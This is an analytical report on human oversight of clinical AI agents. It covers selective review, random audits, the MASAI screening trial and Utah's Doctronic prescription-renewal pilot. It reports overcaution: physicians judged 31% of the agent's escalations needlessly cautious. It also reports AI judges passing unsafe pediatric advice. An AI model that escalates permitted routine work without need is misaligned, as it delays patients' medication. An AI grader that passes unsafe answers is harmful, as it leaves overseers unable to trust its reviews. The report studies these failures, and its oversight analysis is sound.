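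After three months, the clinic would have 30 results. If its physicians had caught 12 of the errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 25% and 58%. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming that a signed file is safe. But the planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones. If the agent overlooks drugs started in hospital, the test cases should include summaries with a drug missing. A clinic that plants only wrong doses will overestimate its catch rate and won't learn whether its physicians would catch an error like the one involving the woman on lisinopril.

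## Choosing which cases a person reviews

A physician can check every message in a clinic whose AI drafts 20 a day, but full review becomes impractical at larger volumes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's documentation system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Having a second clinician spend one minute on each note would take almost 17,000 hours a week, the working time of more than 400 people. An organisation that requires full review without paying for those hours will get signatures from people who haven't read what they are signing.

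In selective review, a person reviews only some cases, chosen by risk, uncertainty or random sampling. If the AI can act on its own output, it operates autonomously in the remaining cases. The rule for choosing cases therefore determines which errors nobody can catch at sign-off.

### Four ways to choose

An organisation can choose cases by severity, meaning the harm an error could do. A clinic might send every renewal of a blood thinner to a physician and let renewals of skin creams through without review. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) suggests sending rare, atypical and urgent cases to reviewers. Severity rules are simple and don't depend on the AI's estimate of its own accuracy. But they miss errors in cases that look harmless, and a case may look harmless only because the AI has missed something. In the invented clinic, the lisinopril renewal looks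 routine because the agent has overlooked the spironolactone.

Choosing by uncertainty means reviewing the cases in which the system gives its own answer a low probability. This works well if most errors are in those cases. Decision2Care, the emergency-care agent, made only four of its 70-odd wrong diagnoses in the half of cases where it was most confident. This method always misses confident errors like those four. Bao and colleagues traced each of them to one imaging report, so a single document can be enough to make a system confidently wrong. Missing facts can have the same effect, since a drug that isn't in the system's data doesn't lower its confidence.

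Another option is to have two systems judge the same case and send a person the cases on which they disagree. This catches a confident error if the other system answers differently, but misses errors that both make, which are common even when the systems were built separately. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program, which failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

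Medical AI has the same problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output, on a tool that advises on children's care. The judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89–100% of those physicians had rated unsafe, so any two judges could have disagreed on at most about a fifth of them.

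The second system should also answer without seeing the first system's conclusion. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the AI gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first.

A random sample is as likely to include an error the AI made with high confidence as one it made with low confidence. But reviewers who read a random 5% of cases will miss about 95% of the errors. Random sampling therefore does little to protect individual patients, but it is the best way to measure what the other methods miss. An organisation can combine the methods, for example by using severity rules for a few dangerous drugs, an uncertainty score for everything else, and a random sample of whatever remains.

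### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A risk score selects 200 cases for review, and these contain 40 of the errors. The reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see, so they correct 30. Twenty errors remain, ten that the reviewers missed and ten in cases that nobody opened. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would leave 12 or 13 errors but would take five times the work.

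| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, chosen by a score that finds 80% of the errors | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 200, chosen by a score that finds half of the errors | 25 | About 19 | About 31 |
| 200, chosen at random | 10 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 37 or 38 | 12 or 13 |

The general rule is:

errors remaining = total errors × (1 − share of errors selected × catch rate)

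The number of errors that remain depends heavily on the score. If it finds only half of the errors, about 31 remain, and the reviewers cannot catch 25 of those however careful they are.

A catch rate of 75% is optimistic, because most experiments with planted errors found rates below 50%. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, using the good score would leave 38 errors and reviewing every case would leave 35. An organisation with reviewers like these would gain very little from paying for full review, and should first find out why they miss so many errors.

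The comparison also assumes that reviewers are equally careful however many cases they have. If the organisation can pay for only 1,000 minutes of review, reviewers can spend five minutes on each of the 200 selected cases or one minute on each of all 1,000. Full review does better only if reviewers catch more than 60% of the errors at one minute per case.

These figures don't include false overturns, in which a reviewer replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one. Full review exposes 950 correct outputs to this risk, compared with 160 under selective review. If reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the correct outputs they saw, each approach would leave about 22 errors.

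### Reviewing cases with too little evidence

It is hard to get a good risk score by asking the AI how sure it is. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a different question, whether the record contains enough evidence to support a diagnosis.

Their agent used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. In most of the tests, it questioned a simulated patient, ordered examinations and tests whose results came from the case record, and chose a diagnosis. The software then scored each case as follows:

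1. It removed the diagnosis and the agent's reasoning, leaving only the history, examination findings, laboratory results and scans.
2. The same model rated this evidence on five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The software read the probability of each level directly instead of asking for a written answer.
3. It corrected the probabilities for the model's general preference for some levels, which the researchers had measured by giving it empty or meaningless text.
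4. It gave the levels values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averaged them according to their probabilities.

The highest-scoring half of cases skipped review, and the rest would go to a clinician. The score can't show whether the agent's diagnosis fits the evidence, because the model rates the evidence without access to that diagnosis.

Qiu and colleagues compared the evidence score with three others on 551 patients with common acute conditions. The first was the probability that the model gave to the words of its own diagnosis. With that score, 89.8% of the diagnoses in the accepted half were right, compared with 98.9% for the evidence score. The second was the model's written estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely it was that the evidence sufficed. More than 60% of cases got 0.95 or 1.0, so there was no clear cutoff. The third, which was the strongest of the three, came from running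 the whole consultation five times and checking whether the diagnoses agreed. It matched the evidence score but needed about five times the computing.

| Cases | Agent right overall | Right in the half accepted by evidence score | Right in the half accepted by five-run agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
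| 274 from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% (225 of the cases) |

For the acute conditions, only three of the agent's 88 wrong diagnoses were in the half that would have skipped review. Among the patients with abdominal pain, about ten wrong diagnoses would have skipped it. In one of these cases, the patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, but the agent diagnosed only pain from the stones. The evidence score was high, at 0.853, because the evidence was there, though the agent had misread it. When the agent repeated the consultation four times, it got the diagnosis right each time.

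On the cases from many specialties, neither method was close to safe. The agent wasn't good enough at the underlying task, and choosing which cases a person reviews can't make up for that. With larger models, accuracy on the half of cases that the evidence score accepted rose to 81% and 86%, still well below the study's 95% target.

In the study's last group, 181 patients with liver cancer, the agent's score depended on the work of radiologists, who had largely made the diagnosis already. With full records, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right. This fell to 94.5% when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the scan reports, and to 84.6% when they removed the reports entirely. Over all 181 patients, the agent with full records was no more accurate than a simple search for cancer terms in the scan reports.

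Qiu and colleagues therefore propose that a hospital test the method on 120 to 300 of its own cases before launch. The hospital would let cases skip sign-off only if it could be 95% confident that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses were right. If the evidence score failed this test, the hospital would try five-run agreement, and if that failed too, clinicians would review every case. In simulations, this procedure rejected both methods every time for the mixed specialties, even with the target lowered to 90%. The procedure seems the most useful part of the study, because it gives a hospital a definite way to find out when neither method is reliable enough to let cases skip sign-off.

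The test was retrospective and no clinician reviewed the deferred cases, so the study doesn't show how many errors in those cases a reviewer would have caught or how long review would have taken. The same model also simulated the patients who answered the agent's questions, and real patients forget things and contradict themselves. The researchers graded only the final diagnosis, although the agent had used its prescribing tool in 93% of the acute cases. Chen (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, warns that an AI system can reach a correct diagnosis through unsafe intermediate decisions. Some of the cases that skipped review and were graded as correct may therefore have included a dangerous prescription.

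### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is the best-tested use of selective review. Under standard double reading, radiologists in short-staffed programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the large Swedish trial that found more cancers with AI support, used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The software, Transpara, scored each AI-group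 scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but hid the marks until the radiologist chose to display them. Radiologists were instructed to do this at the end of the reading.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
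|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

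Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have found, and a few may never have caused harm.

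A person still read every scan in MASAI. The trial is good evidence for dropping the second reader on lower-risk scans, but it didn't test dropping both. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, suggests how many cancers the remaining reader finds in those scans. With version 1.7 of the software, apparently the one MASAI used, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, the top risk group, and 12.9% had scored lower. If the same share applied in MASAI, a single radiologist found about 44 of the 338 cancers in scans that scored below 10. Only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, and a newer version of the software did no better on these. Some of those tumours were probably not visible at screening, but a low score doesn't rule out cancer.

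The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing scans for double reading from the effect of the AI's marks, since the AI group had both. Hernström and colleagues showed readers the risk score, hoping it would make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more suspicious of high-risk scans. This approach relies on people's tendency to follow the AI. It seems to have worked here, but it might work less well with software that was wrong more often.

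Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used disagreement between the AI and radiologists to choose cases for further review. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. But it doesn't reduce the number of scans radiologists read, so it is better suited to a programme that wants to find more cancers than to one that is short of radiologists.

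### Sending reviewers too much

A cautious organisation that lowers the threshold for review until a person checks almost every case can cause alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts stop considering each one properly. Qiu and colleagues note that requiring clinicians to verify every case can lead to reflexive dismissal or habitual overriding. Epic's original sepsis model produced about seven false alarms at Michigan for every correct one, a rate that could easily cause alert fatigue.

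In the 1,000-case example, suppose the organisation sends 600 cases to reviewers instead of 200, and these contain 47 of the 50 errors. If the reviewers still catch 75%, about 15 errors remain instead of 20. But they now find an error in about one case in 17 instead of one in seven, and they have three times as many cases to read. If their catch rate falls below about 64%, they correct fewer errors than they did with 200 cases. These numbers are hypothetical, and an organisation could find its own by planting errors before and after it changes the threshold.

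A high rate of dismissed alerts can reflect good judgment as well as fatigue. In the MASAI trial, the software marked the riskiest 1.2% of scans as extra high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Given the trial's results, most of those dismissals were probably right, and following every flag would have sent hundreds more women for tests. To tell good judgment from fatigue, an organisation has to check a sample of dismissed cases against the patients' later outcomes.

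The number of cases sent for review should depend on how many the staff can review properly. If an important rule for selecting cases produces more than that, the organisation needs to add reviewers or use the AI more narrowly. It can also drop rules that have rarely led to a correction, unless the error they are meant to catch could kill someone.

### Random audit

A random audit checks a sample of the cases that the selection rule left out. It is necessary even when every uncertain case goes to a person because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, an AI judge cannot refer failures it does not detect.

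Without an audit, a failing score can make the AI seem more accurate. In the 1,000-case example, reviewers using the good score correct 30 errors. If a software update makes the score worse, so that it finds only half of the errors, they correct about 19, and the number of errors that nobody reviews rises from 10 to 25. A manager who sees only the reviewers' figures might conclude that the AI now makes fewer mistakes. Only checking a sample of the other 800 cases would reveal the problem, because their error rate would be about 3% instead of just over 1%.

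The sample has to be larger when errors are rarer. If a share *p* of cases contains an error, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*.

| True error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the good score, 1.25% of the unreviewed cases contain an error, so the audit needs about 240 cases. That is more than the 200 that reviewers already check, though the organisation could spread the work over several months. An audit of 240 is large enough only if auditors notice every error. If they catch 75%, the audit needs about 320 cases.

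Finding one error shows that a problem exists but gives only a poor estimate of how common it is. For a serious harm that occurs in about 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest a sample of around 1,000, which should contain about ten instances. Even then, finding ten would be compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 1.8%. For very rare and serious errors, no affordable audit will be large enough, so detection will have to depend more on severity rules and incident reports.

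Auditors, like reviewers, should judge each case before they see the AI's answer. When people review the cases on which two systems disagree, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also auditing some of the cases on which the systems agree.

Audit results can also set the threshold for review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which a person checks every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. Suppose that share is 5%, and the organisation wants no more than 20% of the AI's errors to go unreviewed. Each error that a spot check finds above the threshold represents about 20 such errors, most of them unseen, so the method raises the threshold by a large step and sends more cases to people. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With these settings, the upward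 step is 75 times the downward one. Over time, the share of errors that go unreviewed settles near 20%, even if the AI changes or the confidence score is poor, though a poor score means people have to review more cases.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on screening harmful requests to chatbots, text annotation and data labelling, not on patients. The method assumes that the person corrects every error in every case they check, which the experiments with clinicians contradict. The guarantee is also weak when errors are few. With 5% spot checks, the margin it allows above the target is at least 20 divided by the number of errors the AI has made. After the 50 errors in the example, the share of errors that escaped review could be 40 percentage points or more above the target and still be within the guarantee. Reducing the margin to five points would take at least 400 errors, or 8,000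 cases at the same error rate. A large hospital network might see that many cases in a few weeks, but a small clinic could take years.

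## Letting an AI agent act in a care pathway

When people review only some cases, an AI agent can act alone on the rest, so someone has to decide in advance what it may do. The agent's scope of authority is the written list of actions it may take, for which patients and under what conditions. "Renew routine prescriptions" would be too vague, because the agent would have to decide which prescriptions are routine.

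### Writing down the limits

In October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing agency signed an agreement with Doctronic that lets the company's AI agent renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The agreement is a real example of a scope of authority. Most of the limits on the agent come from Doctronic's own proposal, which the agreement requires the company to follow.

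| Part of the scope | Doctronic's limits | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; no new prescriptions and no changes to treatment | Very little |
| Patients | Utah residents who prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle | Which patients are too ill or too complicated |
| Drugs | 192 listed entries; no controlled substances | Whether riskier drugs need stricter rules |
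| Escalation | A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, conflicting information, clinical complexity, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | How much complexity is too much |
| Reversal | A pharmacist can refer a renewal to a physician | How to withdraw a renewal once the patient has the tablets |
| Expiry | 12 months, with one possible extension; a limited number of refills before the patient must see a clinician | How many refills, and whether new software needs new tests |

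The agreement is much more precise about drugs than about patients. For example, it doesn't require the AI to send every pregnant patient to a physician, although lisinopril can harm a fetus. Doctronic's AI may well escalate such a case as clinically complex, but an auditor can hardly check whether an agent followed a rule about complexity, while a rule about pregnancy would be easy to check.

A clinic can also limit the damage from a bad renewal by authorising less medication at a time. With a 30-day supply, the woman on lisinopril would be due for another check two months sooner than with a 90-day supply, though that might still be too late because her potassium could become dangerous within weeks. Refusing a renewal can do harm too. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke while the case waits for a physician, so the scope should cover what happens in the meantime.

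The same headings would work for other agents. An agent that phones patients after they leave hospital might have authority to ask about symptoms and book an appointment, but not to tell anyone that a symptom is harmless. An unnecessary appointment wastes half an hour, but a patient who is told that chest pain is nothing to worry about may not call again. An agent that collects home blood-pressure readings could remind patients to take them and alert a nurse to a high one, while a clinician keeps control of the medication dose.

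An AI agent's authority to act should expire when its software changes, as well as on a set date. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and using clinical outcomes to train the AI, but it does not require an updated agent to repeat the earlier phases of review. The version that later runs without physicians may therefore differ from the one they checked at the start. A clinic could specify that each major update suspends the agent's authority until the new version passes the same tests.

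### The American Medical Association's four questions

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", according to Kallur's summary in the National Law Review. An agent's authority and oversight can change with the evidence, its performance, the risk or the technology. The framework is not binding, but it sets out four questions for clinics to consider.

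The AMA first asks about function, meaning what clinical task the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting. For the invented clinic, "renewing prescriptions" would not be specific enough, because the agent takes a history, checks for drug interactions and judges whether the treatment still works. It could do one of these tasks well and another badly.

The clinic next has to explain how it knows the agent can do the task and how much harm a failure would cause. The AMA wants clinicians to consider performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and how well the evidence fits their patients, and to be stricter where failure would do more harm. A clinic might therefore let an agent renew a hay-fever tablet long before it lets one renew a blood thinner.

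The clinic defines what the agent has authority to do and how people or institutions will supervise it. The AMA recommends often reviewing both the evidence and that authority, so an agent can lose permissions it once had.

The AMA bases responsibility for an agent's risks and outcomes on how much authority and control each party had, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have prevented the harm. The law on liability may divide responsibility differently.

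These are good questions, but they don't include a threshold for passing. One clinic could grant an agent authority after 250 clean reviews and another could wait for 25,000, and both would be following the principle. Utah has had to choose a number, and its pilot shows how much that choice matters.

### Utah's waiver

Software cannot ordinarily authorise a prescription in Utah. The legislature created the state's AI office in 2024 and allowed it to adjust rules for limited, supervised tests, but only with the consent of the agency that regulates the field, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the company Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections,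 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Besides allowing renewals, the waiver frees Doctronic's AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, although Doctronic must log every decision. The physician who first prescribed the drug may never hear about the renewal. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors. Doctronic sends its refill data to Surescripts, the prescription-data network, where doctors can find it through their record systems if they look. This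 matters because the patient's own doctor is the person most likely to know that a hospital has just added spironolactone.

Doctronic also has a financial reason to want less physician review. It charges a temporary fee of $4 per renewal, which may fall as the programme grows, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. At $100 an hour, the rate that Hyperscribe's testers assumed for clinicians' time, a three-minute review would cost $5, so Doctronic would lose money on every renewal a physician signs off.

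### Which drugs the agent may renew

The agreement's 192 entries include vitamin E, hay-fever tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, non-insulin diabetes treatments and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explained in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring".

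The list doesn't seem to follow that last exclusion. It includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the office gave kidney tests as an example of useful information for patients taking it. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust by blood test, and both drugs in the invented case. Doctors check potassium in patients who take those two together. This matters because the office used the exclusion to argue that access to full medical records would improve safety only modestly.

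The office was deciding whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's record from an ordinary clinic or hospital. It considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew only if it retrieved the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend both to the patient, but could still renew if the patient declined, after recording the reason.
- Nothing would change.

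It chose the middle option, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might have no record to retrieve. The strict option would have excluded fewer of them than that figure suggests, because anyone without a record could still have qualified by taking the free appointment. Some people might have good reasons to refuse the appointment, but requiring a conversation with a clinician before a machine takes over renewals seems a fairly small burden.

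The office was tougher on individual drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and thought the same reasoning applied to the rest of its class. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill and sending any worrying answer to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test on file. A scope of authority should contain rules like these, because each one names a drug, a condition and a consequence.

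Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and removed several risky drugs, but flecainide stayed on it. The office proposed the new safeguards after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised particular drugs, which is decent evidence that the medical board could have contributed before the launch. The state has since removed one drug, clarified the process for certain others and strengthened its requirements on medical records, according to slides prepared for the medical board (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

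### The board's request and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board put its request for immediate suspension in writing on 20 April 2026. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that Doctronic reported to the state monthly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it could issue such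 letters only through public meetings.

The reply was convincing about April but much less so about the later phases. In April a physician was signing off each renewal, so suspending the pilot would have prevented only the errors that physicians missed. But the board objected to software authorising refills, which is the pilot's aim. The state promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but did not specify what results would meet that standard.

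The board may also have overstated how much judgment goes into ordinary refills. The AI office noted in the May memorandum that covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Doctronic's list of questions looks quite thorough compared with the review a tired physician gives when clearing a queue.

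The office acknowledged a weakness in its own comparison. A pharmacist meets the patient and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but an agent working by text has neither advantage. It also handles long-term treatment, where changes since the last visit matter most.

### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report percentages but not the number of patients, so the table applies those percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

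| What happened | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of those | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information | 9% of those | 65 |
| Neither the first nor a second physician found the renewal appropriate | 3% of those | 22 |
| The AI escalated the case | 28% | 280 |
| The physician agreed with the escalation | 69% of those | 193 |
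| The physician found it overcautious | 31% of those | 87 |

Most of the 65 objections were requests for something like a confirmatory laboratory result, so they don't show that 65 patients would have been harmed. Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed. In its status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that none of the reported cases rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

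Physicians' rate of agreement with the AI rises from 91% to 97% if approval by either of two physicians counts as agreement. But according to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician looked at cases where the first had objected. If nobody rechecked the 655 cases where the first physician had not objected, the second review could only raise the rate. A fairer test would give the second physician a mix of both kinds of case without revealing the first physician's opinion. It would also help support the claim in the state's slides for the board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another.

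Reducing the 87 overcautious escalations would save physicians time and get patients their tablets sooner. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed overcaution in a new system and wrote of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen", TechTarget reports. Tuning would let the agent decide harder cases, where the existing figures give little indication of how often it would be right. Doctronic would need fresh reviews of the previously escalated cases.

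Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned of what she calls scope creep. Once an organisation has accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first faced. Doctronic left out injectables for safety, but already hopes to add them once it has shown that the system works.

There is less evidence of benefit than of agreement. The AI office cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, in which he includes being unable to afford the drug. A renewal agent could address only part of that 30%. After three months, the office had anecdotes about convenience and more thorough histories but no robust evidence, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

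Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. The state had commissioned an independent review and set up a joint working group with the medical board. The agreement expires on 24 October 2026 unless the state extends it for up to 12 months.

### What 250 reviews can prove

Press reports differ on how many cases physicians must approve before the agent starts acting ahead of their review. The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total, but Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's drug list uses nine classes, so that would have meant 2,250 reviews.

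If physicians reviewed one renewal for each of 250 patients and found none unsafe, the agent's true rate of unsafe renewals could still be about 1.2%. An agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no unsafe renewals in a sample of that size.

The same calculation sets the size of a random audit. By the rule of three, *n* clean reviews put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on the true rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

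| Reviews with nothing unsafe | Highest plausible rate | Unsafe renewals per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Finding no unsafe renewals in 250 reviews is not enough to distinguish an agent that never issues them from one that would issue 1,200 in every 100,000. That rate might be tolerable for skin creams, but few people would accept it for blood thinners.

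Clean reviews of a mix of drugs are even weaker evidence about the dangerous ones. Five of the 192 entries on the list are drugs that prevent clots. If the 250 renewals were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven would involve these drugs. Even if seven reviews were all clean, the true rate of unsafe renewals for these drugs could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence (calculated exactly, because the rule of three is inaccurate for small samples). The state could fix this by requiring a separate number of reviews for each risky class, much as press reports had described.

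The rule also assumes that physicians notice every unsafe renewal. If they caught only 30%, about the share of errors physicians caught in drafted patient messages, 250 reviews with no detected errors would be compatible with 4% of renewals being unsafe, or 4,000 in 100,000.

In the agreement's second phase, physicians would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the agent had sent it. If those reviews also found no problems, the limit would fall to 0.24%. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample in that phase. If this means 100 reviews instead of 1,000, a second phase with no problems would on its own rule out only rates above 3%, compared with 0.3% under the original plan. The AI office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the plan may have changed, or the article may be mistaken. Either way, the state should publish how many renewals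 physicians will review before the phase begins, because patients will already have their tablets when a physician finds a problem.

A small first phase is still useful for catching a bad agent. If one renewal in 20 were unsafe and physicians noticed them, 250 reviews would almost certainly expose the problem. But a good result from a phase of this size is a weak reason to remove the physicians.

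### Agreement with a physician who sees the same information

Utah's physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the AI and the physician could reach the same wrong answer, and the case would count as a success.

In the invented clinic, ten of the 865 proposed renewals are wrong. Suppose seven are wrong because of a fact missing from the agent's summary, and the physician reads only the summaries. The physician catches the other three errors and approves everything else, including those seven, so the agreement rate is 99.7%. If the physician instead opened every patient's full record and caught all ten errors, the agreement rate would fall to 98.8% even though the review was better.

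The missing information can be ordinary. The prescription network shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its May memorandum that the network does not reliably show blood results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital letters. An interviewee told Drug Topics (2026) that the pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but Doctronic's AI cannot. A physician reviewing the AI's notes remotely cannot measure it either.

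The reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic, which had an interest in the result, and they could see the company's recommendations as they reviewed them. They may have been conscientious, and they did object to 9% of the recommendations. Still, the people whose agreement decides whether an agent gets more authority should not work for the company that makes it.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the medical board in June that agreement rates do not by themselves show an agent is safe to work alone. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems or contributes to medication errors, and opposed autonomous renewals until that evidence exists. This is a demanding standard that ordinary refills have never had to meet, but one flaw in an agent could affect every patient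 who uses it, whereas a physician's bad habits affect only that physician's patients.

The state's independent review could settle much of this if the reviewers do more than verify Doctronic's figures. They could take a random sample of renewals, obtain the full records, and ask physicians to decide each case without seeing the AI's answer. They could also call the patients a month later to learn some of what the records lack. Reviewing 300 renewals at 15 minutes each would take about 75 hours, a small amount of work for a test that other states may copy. Reviewing some ordinary physicians' refills in the same way would show whether the agent does better or worse than current care. The case for removing human reviewers depends on that comparison.

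### Agents outside the pilots

Utah is unusual in letting software move towards making clinical decisions itself. When the State of Utah listed the already available benefits of healthcare AI, it named note-taking during visits, answers to doctors' questions from published evidence, information for patients, and help with paperwork, all of which leave treatment decisions to a person. Most of the research that Fan and colleagues mapped also took place outside real care.

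This may change quickly. Utah also has an agreement with the company Legion Health and has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona, and a federal research agency has begun a programme to build agents that manage heart disease, a much larger job than renewing a prescription. An agent that changed doses would influence the evidence for its later decisions, because each new blood pressure reading would partly reflect the previous dose it chose.

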